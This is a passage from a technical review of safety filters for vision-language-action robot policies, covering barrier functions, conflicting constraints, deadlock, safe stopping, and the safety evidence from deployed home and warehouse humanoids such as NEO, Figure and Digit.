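A developer can also move the constraint inside the policy's own calculation, without retraining. π0.5 takes about ten steps to refine random noise into an action chunk. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the chunk after each of those steps:

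1. Software adds up the commanded velocities to predict where the gripper will be at each of the next ten control steps.
2. It checks that the clearance, beyond a margin of 1 centimetre, never falls below a tenth of its previous value from one predicted position to the next.
3. If the check fails, the software finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that satisfies it.
4. The network continues refining the corrected chunk.

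An ordinary barrier filter checks only the next command, so it may have to make a large correction late. This method can spread small corrections over earlier actions, and the network can adjust the rest of the chunk to fit them.

On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 completed 50.9% of tasks alone, 68.1% with AEGIS and 81.6% with this method. On the long tasks, the completion rates were 35.8%, 43.8% and 76.8%. Collision avoidance rose less, from 77.9% with AEGIS to 82.8%. The arm passes the same obstacles several times in the long tasks, so the large gain there fits the idea that the harm from corrections accumulates.

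The method took obstacle positions from the simulator and guarded only the gripper. In one task it avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS. The corrected chunk is closer to what the policy would produce, but it still takes the arm to places that the demonstrations may not cover.

### Whether the filter can come off

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* for leaving the filter out of the finished robot if the policy has learned to respect its constraints. They corrected the policy's actions during training and added a reward for respecting the barrier condition. Their humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. They note that humanoids have little computing time to spare and often measure their own state inaccurately, which makes a filter less reliable. They also warn that a policy trained with a filter but without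 the extra reward may never learn the constraint.

Cui and colleagues also remove the filter. In their method, FailBank, the policy keeps control while a barrier filter records the corrections it would have made. Software selects the corrections that look useful and uses them, along with successful actions that needed no correction, to adjust the policy. The researchers don't let the filter act during collection because its interventions would change what they record. When they let it act on one task, it rescued 5 of 46 runs but spoiled 8 others, and 88.9% of the recorded failures then came from the filter's interference.

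Across ten simulated tasks, FailBank raised π0.5's average success from 66.0% to 74.5%. The benchmark's penalty for unwanted contact fell from 47.8 to 30.8, close to the 29.0 that AEGIS achieved with far lower task success. FailBank's penalty is still almost two-thirds of the original, so the improved policy does not replace a safety layer.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a policy may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. Penalising corrections can reduce this. Cinun and Hu tested several trained policies on their training maps with the filter off and on:

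| Training method | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Filter that checks only present clearances | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The last row shows how much each policy depends on its filter. CBF-RL's failure rates with and without the filter are almost equal, which supports the claim that its policy learns the constraint. But the policy still collided, fell or hit a wall in nearly 10% of runs, so learning the constraint didn't make it safe. SAFTER's policy had the lowest failure rate without a filter, at 4.9%, but with the filter its rate was 0.3%.

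Those maps were familiar, whereas Huang and colleagues also removed the filter in unfamiliar conditions, which makes their test more relevant to a home. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions with obstacles like those in training in 80% of runs after diverse training and 65% after multi training. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, π0.5 avoided collisions in every run in all four cases.

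The evidence therefore favours keeping the filter wherever the robot can measure its surroundings well enough to use one. Training can make interventions rarer and less disruptive, but learned behaviour is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where a household robot most needs protection. The filter doesn't guarantee safety, though. Even with the filter on, SAFTER failed in 38.6% of runs on its hardest map, because the safety proof covers only a simplified model of the robot.

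### Why studies disagree about task success

Some of these studies find that a filter ruins the policy's performance, and others find that it helps. The following figures count a task as completed even if the robot broke a constraint while doing it. The filters act on policies trained without them. The InteR-VLA rows average its two tasks with normal data.

| Test | Hazard | Filter | Success without | Success with |
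|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, simulation | Moving ball | Barrier function | 70% | 4% |
| PACS, real arm | Person | Braking | 79% | 80% |
| InteR-VLA, π0.5 | Fixed, on the direct path | Barrier function | 37.5% | 5% |
| InteR-VLA, GR00T N1.5 | Fixed, on the direct path | Barrier function | 52.5% | 40% |
| FailBank, π0.5 | Fixed, near the target | AEGIS | 66.0% | 49.1% |
| English and colleagues, π0.5 | Fixed, near the target or on the path | AEGIS | 50.9% | 68.1% |

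A filter can raise the success rate only where collisions were causing failures. On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 hit something in about four out of five runs, so preventing collisions probably avoided more failures than the corrections caused. In the onion task, the policy was already succeeding and rarely hit anything, so the filter could only lower the success rate.

The space around the target also matters. In Cui and colleagues' tests, AEGIS raised success on one tomato task from 85% to 94% but lowered it on a harder version from 74.0% to 28.7%. It made almost no difference on the harder mango task. An average over such tasks depends heavily on which ones the benchmark includes.

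Braking leaves success unchanged when the hazard goes away by itself, as a hand does after taking a block. None of these studies tests PACS with an obstacle that stays on the path, where it would do badly, so its lead over barrier functions doesn't show that it is better in general. The result also depends on the policy. With the same demonstrations and filter, GR00T N1.5 completed eight times as many tasks as π0.5.

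Two studies disagree about how the AEGIS filter affects π0.5's success on SafeLIBERO's long tasks. Hu and colleagues found that it lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%, while English and colleagues found that it raised success from 35.8% to 43.8%. The studies' success rates differ by 18.5 percentage points without the filter but only 2.5 with it, so nearly all the disagreement comes from how well the unfiltered policy did.

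The filters do much better when only safe successes count. In InteR-VLA's tests, π0.5 completed almost 90% fewer tasks with the filter, but its safe success rate rose from 0% to 5% because every run without the filter involved a collision.

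## When the rules clash or stopping is dangerous

A safety layer can have accurate data on every hazard and still have no good command to send. Its rules may contradict one another, its corrections may cancel out the policy's commands, or the stop it falls back on may hurt someone.

### When no command satisfies every rule

Suppose a person 0.8 metres away walks towards a wheeled robot at 1.6 metres per second. As in the earlier example, a barrier function with α = 2 requires the robot to reverse at at least 1.0 metre per second. This time, the robot is also only 0.1 metres from the safety margin of a wall behind it, so the wall's constraint limits its reversing speed to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second. No speed meets both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution.

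*FAITH* (2026) points out that the usual filter doesn't define a least harmful command for such a case. Moving hazards are the main cause, because a robot that starts in the safe set and can stop instantly satisfies every stationary constraint by standing still (*Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains*, 2026).

The most common remedy is to let the program break a constraint at a price. Each constraint gets a slack variable t, the amount by which the command breaks it, and a weight w. The program then minimises

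‖u − u_policy‖² + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

If the person's constraint has a much larger weight than the wall's, the robot reverses at 1.0 metre per second and breaks the wall's limit. If the wall's weight is much larger, the robot reverses at 0.2 metres per second and lets the person come too close. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for a robot backed into a corner by a moving obstacle.

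They argue for penalties that grow in proportion to the slack, as above, instead of with its square. With equal, heavily weighted squared penalties, the robot in the example would reverse at about 0.6 metres per second and break both limits by 0.4. In a simulated humanoid test with one impossible constraint, proportional penalties broke only that constraint, while two methods with squared penalties broke 28 and 29 constraints. When the constraints are compatible and the weights are high enough, proportional penalties leave the answer unchanged.

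Slack also avoids the delay of finding out that a problem has no solution. Morton and colleagues found that one standard solver could take over 90 milliseconds to report this for the humanoid, whose controller needed a command every millisecond. Their own solver returned a usable command in less than 0.2 milliseconds on average.

However, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains, slack guarantees that the program has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. The engineer who sets the weights decides in advance what the robot will hit. The choice between a person and a wall is easy, but no weighting gives a good result if a toddler is sitting behind the robot.

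Weights can also let a large gain on a minor rule outweigh a small loss on a major one. Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, prevent this with strict ranks. A person holds a handle on their robot arm, as a patient might during rehabilitation. The program works through the ranks in order, and each rank may use only the freedom that the higher ones leave:

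1. Obey the joint limits and avoid collisions, without exception.
2. Keep the handle's response to the person as close as possible to what the controller intended.
3. Limit the arm's kinetic energy, with slack if necessary.
4. Keep the rest of the arm's motion close to the original command.

Luo and colleagues rank collisions above energy because a collision may do damage at once, whereas a brief excess of energy may be tolerable. They add that the right energy limit varies from person to person. In this example the energy limit also ranks below the feel of the handle, so performance takes priority over a safety rule. Ranking can't help when two rules in the top rank conflict, as the rules about avoiding the person and the wall would.

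Filters for VLAs can use a simpler ranking. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the action chunk as a path to follow and let the arm leave it whenever staying on it would break a safety constraint.

A certified fallback avoids such conflicts by acting earlier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a method called gatekeeper, which calculates how long the policy can continue while still leaving the backup controller a verified way to take over. If that time is zero, the backup takes over immediately. This method limits where the robot can work. To guarantee an escape from anyone who might walk up at 1.6 metres per second, the robot would have to stay out of narrow kitchens when people are around.

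Some research filters, like Agarwal's, have no remedy and pass the policy's command through uncorrected. This keeps an experiment running, but it would be a poor default in a home because it removes the protection when the robot may need it most.

### Deadlock and chatter

The filter can also leave the robot stuck, as when the policy drives a gripper straight towards a vase and the filter slows it almost to a halt. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes keeping the collision constraint strict and adding a route around the obstacle as a soft goal, so that the filter favours safe commands that lead past it.

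A small sideways movement may be enough to free the robot, depending on the controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) studies a single round obstacle. With the original controller, every path that started in a certain region led to a standstill point on the obstacle's edge. After training, all the paths in the test reached the goal. Simple linear controllers can't eliminate such a point, and at best nearby paths lead away from it. A corner between a sofa and a wall is probably worse than a vase, because sliding along either side can lead the robot further in. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Ames, 2026) lists other side effects of filters, including endless loops.

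Chattering, the rapid back-and-forth between a controller and its filter, can also weaken the safety guarantee. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that the filter's model of the robot may be inaccurate for such fast changes, and proposes looking more steps ahead to reduce chattering.

A minimum hold time breaks the cycle more directly. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), the learned controller regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives how long each controller must stay in charge to keep the system's state bounded. Suppose the robot's deviation from its target can grow by a factor κ after a switch, but shrinks by a factor ρ at every step. After τ steps the combined factor is κρ^τ, which is below 1 if

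τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum hold is seven steps, or about a third of a second at 20 steps per second. In a home robot, the hold should apply only before the safety layer returns control to the policy. Requiring the policy to stay in control for seven steps as well would delay an urgent takeover.

A timer can limit how long a deadlock lasts. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) requires the robot to return to a chosen set of states within a fixed time. If the limit is 30 seconds and the backup needs 8 seconds to return the robot, the backup takes over after 22 seconds at the latest. An arm stuck beside a box would at least return to open space, where the policy could try again.

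Smooth blending replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) × policy's command + λ × safe command

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its edge, where the safe controller has full control. A learned parameter p sets how close to the edge most of the rise happens. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 if p = 1 and 0.08 if p = 5.

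The researchers, including Simplex's developer Lui Sha, compared blending with a Simplex switch while policies learned by trial and error. Blending caused no safety violations in four simulated tasks. On the hardest task for Simplex, flying a drone to a target, the switch averaged 50 violations and a reward of 17.5, while blending averaged a reward of 740.8. On a simpler task, regulating blood glucose, neither had any violations and the switch earned slightly more reward. The researchers also ran blending on a real cart that balances a pole, a much simpler system than a household arm.

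If the policy steers left of a vase and the safe controller steers right, blending their commands equally sends the robot straight at it. The blended command therefore needs its own collision check.

### Safe commands that lead to a dead end

A robot that drives into the gap between a bed and a wardrobe to fetch a shoe may hit nothing on the way in, but be unable to turn around at the end. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter should also check whether the policy could still finish the task safely after each action, an approach they call feasible-future decoding.

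In its simplest form, the ideal score is the probability that the policy chooses an action multiplied by the probability that it then finishes safely. If the policy gives the gap a probability of 0.6 but would finish safely from there only 10% of the time, the gap scores 0.06. A longer route with a probability of 0.3 and an 80% chance of a safe finish scores 0.24, so the robot should take it. The second probability depends on the policy, because another controller might be able to reverse out of the gap.

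A robot can't calculate that probability exactly while it works, so the practical version, VICS-G, uses a shortcut:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the robot normally carries it out.
2. If the action repeats one that recently failed or was linked to a collision, or breaks an explicit prohibition, the software considers up to 12 of the policy's most likely actions.
3. It removes those that the policy considers far less likely than its favourite, or that fail basic safety and feasibility checks.
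4. It ranks the rest by the policy's preference, the predicted safety margin of the next movement, and a small correction based on recent progress.
5. If no action survives, the robot carries out the original one.

The tests used three simulated household tasks, each with an ordinary policy and one trained for safety. The comparison method considers only the policy's preference and the safety of the next movement. Safety cost is the total of the penalties for events such as collisions.

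| Task and policy | Success, policy alone | Success, next movement only | Success, VICS-G | Cost, policy alone | Cost, next movement only | Cost, VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ordinary | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find object, ordinary | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find object, safety-trained | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
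| Fetch, ordinary | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

VICS-G reduced cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and barely changed task success. The comparison method had much lower costs, but it completed fewer tasks and its runs ended sooner, which left less time for anything to go wrong.

It isn't clear how much of this came from considering the future. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the correction in step 4, safety costs rose in four of the six settings, but on the ordinary object-finding task they fell and success rose by three percentage points. Step 2 also starts only after a sign of trouble, so the robot would probably drive into the gap the first time. In a separate test on the safety-trained fetch task, the software simulated several possible futures before one early decision. The share of runs that finished without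 any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172. VICS-G also received its safety costs directly from the simulator, and a real home can't provide them.

A robot already in a dangerous situation can try to return to an earlier position. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict collisions, drops and similar hazards shortly before they happen. Another network chooses about once a second whether to continue, save the arm's current position as a waypoint, or return to a saved one. After a return, the policy tries again and may take a different path because its output is partly random.

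In simulation with the π0 policy, the share of runs with a hazard to the robot, such as a collision or a jammed arm, fell from 20.8% to 5.2%. The share in which an object fell or was disturbed dropped from 30.2% to 6.8%, and task success stayed at about 59%. Asking the policy for a new command without moving back reduced those rates only to 16.6% and 13.5%, and halting whenever the network predicted a hazard brought task success close to zero. On a real two-armed robot, hazards fell by about 78% across three tasks with 25 runs each.

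The software limits how often the arm may return to a saved position, so the arm doesn't repeat the same failure forever. But returning can't undo a milk spill, and both networks can be wrong, so the saved positions carry no formal guarantee.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping is the usual last resort, but its effects depend on what the robot is doing. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that interrupting a factory robot partway through an action can itself create risks. Engineers should therefore define approved exit states and test them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments.

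Consider a robot that fries food and serves it. A protective stop could come at any point:

| Situation | Default stop | Better end state |
|---|---|---|
| Pan on a lit hob, gripper empty | The arm freezes and the food keeps heating | Hob off, arm clear of the hob |
| Gripper holding the pan on the hob | The pan keeps heating and the arm blocks anyone who tries to move it | Hob off, gripper open, arm withdrawn |
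| Carrying the hot pan | The arm may sink if the motors lose power; otherwise it holds the pan in people's way | Pan on a heatproof surface that the robot checked before lifting |
| Pouring hot oil | The pan stays tilted and the oil keeps flowing | Pan upright, then held still |
| Handing over a plate | The gripper won't let go, or opens too early | Plate back on the worktop, unless the person already has its weight |

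The better end states all require more than switching the robot off. Several need working motors, and turning off the hob needs a connection to it or an arm that can reach the knob. The robot can make it easier to stop safely while carrying a pan by not lifting the pan until it has found somewhere to put it down. Black-Box Simplex uses the same principle, accepting a command only if a safe ending follows it.

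A gripper that has closed on someone's arm should open, but one that is holding a pan should stay closed, so the safety layer needs a reliable way to tell what the gripper is holding. A stop that keeps the motors on may not release the arm. Cutting the power may not release it either, because some grippers stay closed without power to avoid dropping things.

A two-legged robot may fall if its motors lose power, so before they shut off it has to reach a stable posture, such as a crouch with both feet on the ground. It still has to place its next step safely. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that predicts the motion the planned footholds will produce. If that motion would break a safety rule, the filter searches for other footholds and sends the first of them to the walking policy.

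Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, arrange the options into a ladder for cases where no proposed command is acceptable:

1. Make a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the most recent state in which an acceptable command existed.
3. Ask for more proposals, with more variety and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over remotely.

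The ladder relies on the braking manoeuvre being safe in every state the robot may enter. That is plausible for a wheeled base on a flat floor but false for an arm that is pouring oil and should tilt the pan back before it stops. Zhong and colleagues also recommend recording how often a robot uses each step, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful.

### When the task needs forbidden contact

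Feeding, dressing and wiping all require the robot to touch something that an ordinary collision rule would protect. Turning the rule off for the whole task would also remove protection from everything else nearby. It is better to use a narrower rule that allows contact only between one tool and one surface.

For wiping a table, the filter can stop measuring the distance between sponge and table and limit the force between them instead. If h is the maximum force minus the present force F, and the sponge has stiffness k, the barrier condition limits how fast the hand may press down:

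pressing speed ≤ α × (F_max − F) / k

With a limit of 10 newtons, α = 2 per second and a sponge that pushes back with 1 newton per millimetre, the hand may press down at up to 8 millimetres per second when the force is 6 newtons. At 10 newtons, it may not press any further. The rules about glasses and people nearby do not change. Similarly, the PACS feeding task allowed contact with the face only at very low energy.

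Someone has to decide when a narrower rule applies. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the user states a constraint in words, such as an object to avoid, and a learned filter checks each command against that constraint and the camera images. The filter reduced violations in simulated picking, wiping and stacking, and partly generalized to constraints that weren't in its training. The paper also reports that giving the constraint to the VLA itself can have little effect on its actions, which is a good reason to use a separate filter.

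As with any learned judge, using this to add restrictions is much safer than using it to lift them, because the robot might mistake a remark or a voice on television for permission to touch someone's face.

A sensible design would let anyone in the home tighten a rule, but allow rules to be relaxed only through task modes that the manufacturer has tested. A feeding mode, for example, might let a particular fork touch a seated adult's mouth, and end when the robot withdraws the fork. A carer could adjust the mode's limits within a tested range because, as Luo and colleagues point out, people differ in how much energy they can tolerate. The policy should not be able to select the mode by itself, because it could then relax the rules meant to restrain it.

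### Who decides, and how quickly

In Zhong and colleagues' design, a fixed layer determines which commands are acceptable, and a learned model only ranks those that pass. Even a badly wrong prediction can't make the robot execute a forbidden command, though it might make the robot choose the worst of the permitted ones. In 600 simulated runs, the combination's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the fixed layer alone.

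Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a user's withdrawal of permission from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be physically safe but unwanted. If the owner says "leave that" while the robot is carrying hot oil, the robot should abandon the meal but still put the pan down. But an emergency stop button has to work immediately, even if the pan falls, because the person pressing it may have seen a danger that the robot missed.

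A remote operator can help with problems that fixed rules handle badly, such as a deadlock or an object the robot doesn't recognise. But the operator has to receive the call, look at the camera images, understand the scene and choose an action. If this takes 15 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time, and a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres, so the operator can't protect against a moving hazard. The robot has to reach a state that will stay safe for the whole wait, and for longer if the connection fails. In the frying example, it should turn off the hob before it calls for help.

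The force, speed and collision limits should also apply to the operator's commands. An operator who sees the room through the robot's cameras may miss the same glass bowl the policy missed, and the person in the picture may have moved by the time a command arrives.

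## What deployed home and service robots show

1X's NEO, one of the first humanoids sold to households, costs about $20,000 and in normal operation is controlled by a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Most public evidence about robots like NEO comes from their manufacturers, which publish much more about what the robots can do than about how often a safety layer has to intervene.

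### How many robots, and who controls them

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou thinks that only a few thousand do any work and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. This is one executive's guess, and it doesn't separate robots in homes from those in factories and laboratories.

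No maker appears to have published a count for private homes. The number is probably small, judging by what is known about three of the best-known robots:

- **NEO** was due to reach its first American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first, as Mielnik reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026).
- **Figure's robots** have done chores in homes that the company rented for tests. Its founder, Brett Adcock, says consumer sales will follow only once Figure has proved that the robots are safe and reliable, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).
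- **Tesla's Optimus** won't reach customers before late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Elon Musk blames the hands, durability and AI.

A household humanoid in December 2026 therefore most likely has a remote human operator at least part of the time. If its safety record is good, the operator may deserve much of the credit.

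### NEO's light body

1X relies heavily on the robot's body to protect people. According to the maker's specifications, listed by Mchunu (2026) in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, stands 1.68 metres tall and has a soft polymer lattice under a washable cover. Motors move its joints by pulling cords called tendons. This can keep heavy motors out of the hands and forearms, so less mass is moving when a hand hits someone.

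NEO's light body helps, but the contact formula used earlier for a Franka arm suggests that it still has to slow down near people. If NEO walks into someone's chest, all 30 kilograms count because the whole robot is moving. With the chest's effective mass of 40 kilograms, μ is 17.1 kilograms. The permitted speed for brief contact is then 280 / √(17.1 × 25,000), or about 0.43 metres per second, compared with NEO's walking speed of about 1.4 metres per second.

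Padding alone is unlikely to permit a speed of 1.4 metres per second, because the chest and the cover together would have to be about eleven times softer than the chest alone, and they would compress by 12 centimetres. The calculation treats NEO as one solid block, so joints that give way would lower the force. Even so, the robot probably needs to detect when someone is close and slow down.

NEO is also strong for its weight. 1X says it can lift about 70 kilograms, which takes almost 690 newtons, nearly five times the 140-newton limit for lasting contact with the chest. A soft cover wouldn't reduce that force, so protecting a trapped person depends on force limits in the controller.

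*Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes tactile sensors and force control in NEO's hands. A fingertip sensor provides better information for enforcing a force limit than an estimate from a distant motor. Vargas also notes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

None of these figures reveals whether the same speed and force limits apply to the remote operator, as they should.

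### Figure's learned balance controller

Figure uses learned networks at every level of Helix 02, including the motion controller. System 2 interprets the scene and sets goals. System 1 turns camera images and touch readings into joint targets 200 times a second, and System 0, the motion controller, turns those into motor commands.

System 0 receives only joint readings and the motion of the robot's base. It has no camera input, so it can't respond to a person until contact disturbs the robot's movement. Avoiding contact depends on the two systems above it.

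Figure trained its System 0 network on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, using over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. The company says System 0 ensures that the robot executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably". The training teaches the network to move like a person without falling over, which is different from limiting how hard the robot hits a bystander.

Figure's announcement doesn't mention any fixed limit between System 0 and the motors. The robot may well have some, since motor drives usually limit current. But outsiders can't know what those limits are, or whether Figure chose them to protect people or only the motors.

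Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a sequence of 61 actions performed with plastic dishes. The company published no error rate and didn't say how many attempts it needed, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

Figure's later home trials are more informative. In September 2026 the company tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes the rules in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed or fold towels. Figure had trained it on these chores elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to it. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the entire task without a person intervening for safety.

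Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for a version without the company's large-scale pretraining on human behaviour. This is a strong result for unfamiliar homes, although Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

Counting safety interventions as failures is a good rule, but it hides how often they happened. The other 183 trials could all have ended with a crooked duvet, or many could have ended with someone stopping the robot before it hit a wall, which would be a much more serious safety concern. The rule also implies that people were supervising the robot and ready to step in, which an ordinary owner would not always be.

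### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the home robot maker Figure, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

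Summaries by DDG and the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* list these allegations, among others:

- In impact tests, the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- A malfunctioning robot hit a stainless-steel refrigerator hard enough to leave a gash 6 millimetres deep, and narrowly missed an employee.
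- A robot came within about 60 centimetres of kicking someone in the head.
- Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.
- Employees stood near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.
- The company had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses.

Gruendel also alleges, according to Futurism, that weekly safety meetings became quarterly and that Figure's chief engineer gutted a safety roadmap after investors had seen it.

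Notebookcheck reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. No court had tested the claims at trial by early December 2026. The claims concern events in 2025 or earlier, and Figure has since moved from Figure 02 to Figure 03.

If the complaint describes the impact tests correctly, they show how much force the robot's motors and mass can produce, but not that it moves fast enough near people to produce it. In the simple contact model, force is proportional to speed, so a robot that hits with 20 times the permitted force would have to slow to a twentieth of its speed to comply. A fixed speed limit could enforce that, but a robot that slow would be nearly useless for housework, so developers have a strong incentive to set the limit higher.

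These summaries leave unclear what was in control in the refrigerator and near-kick incidents. A learned policy could have issued a bad command, a motor or sensor fault could have made the robot carry out a good command badly, or an operator could have been driving. The lesson for a safety layer depends on the cause, because a limit on the policy's output wouldn't stop a faulty motor drive, but an independent power cut might.

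### What Google leaves to robot makers

Google supplies models to companies that build robots, so it has to explain which protections those companies must add. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, recommends combining the VLA with three kinds of protection:

- a reasoning model for semantic safety
- low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force control
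- functional safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware

Google offers the reasoning model, and the robot's maker has to provide the rest of the system. Google evaluated its vision-language-action (VLA) model mainly on stationary two-armed robots and says the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside the model card's scope. It tracked collision rates in its safety tests but doesn't report them in the card.

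Parada says the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can also detect people, call a safety tool and bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's own tests, the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

Google doesn't present this as a dependable protective stop. Google DeepMind's page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the new version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the models for safety-critical work. That includes any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which could cover much housework if read literally.

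A language model in the stopping path also adds delay. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) proposes a test of whether language models that direct a humanoid obey five fixed rules. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 metre, and another forbids movement when a person is within 0.5 metres. A third requires the robot to stop when its camera disconnects, and the test allows half a second for a cloud model to respond. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time and could cross the half-metre zone before the model reacted. The paper notes that a deterministic monitor would enforce the camera rule instantly.

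The test also distinguishes a model that slows the robot correctly from one that does not move it at all. Both keep the speed low, but a robot that stays still whenever someone is within a metre would be little help in a kitchen.

A model like ER 2 is more useful for sending an early stop request, for example when it detects a child running towards the kitchen, while a simpler component enforces the stop distance.

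### How Digit's stop evolved

Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that moves containers in warehouses and factories, has the best-documented safety layer of these humanoids. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes several versions of that layer, including one that created a new danger.

| Version | What could stop the robot | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation Digit | Remote emergency stop | Someone had to notice the danger and press the button |
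| First upgrade | External safety controller added | Digit fell if communication failed |
| Later upgrade | Onboard safety PLC with a controlled stop, and a control pendant for staff | Still not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby |
| Planned fifth generation | Onboard detection of people added | Final certification still to come |

The external controller had to communicate with the robot. Cutting the power when a connection fails is a sound default for a fixed arm with brakes, but not for a robot on two legs. Agility had added the controller to make Digit safer, but a communication fault, which would otherwise have been harmless, could now make the heavy robot fall.

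Moving the safety controller into the robot removed its dependence on that outside link. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) lists the new parts, including an emergency stop button on the robot and a safety PLC that meets performance level d, the second-highest grade for reliability. The parts exchange safety messages using FailSafe over EtherCAT, a protocol designed to detect lost or corrupted messages.

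Digit also gained a category 1 stop. It now makes this controlled stop if communication fails, where it previously fell.

During a controlled stop, a controller has to keep the robot balanced and bring it to a stable posture. It may fail if someone presses the stop button while the robot is in mid-stride or leaning over a shelf. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that estimates whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state.

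Agility says the safety PLC intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision, but doesn't explain which component keeps Digit balanced during the stop. If the main control system does, a fault there could disable the balancing that the stop depends on. If the PLC or another independent computer keeps Digit balanced, it needs a working balance controller, which is far more complicated than the usual program for cutting power.

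*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a smaller humanoid, a Unitree G1. The robot carried cubes between two stations in a partly enclosed area of about 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When a stop was needed, a safety PLC sent the robot a message instead of cutting its power through a relay. The PLC can reliably determine when the robot should stop, but stopping still depends on the robot's own software receiving the message and acting on it.

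Agility currently keeps every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers whenever the robot's motion or stability could endanger employees. The company wants its fifth-generation robot to share a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. It expects home use to come much later and to require more advanced technology and stronger evidence.

### Person detection with NVIDIA's Halos

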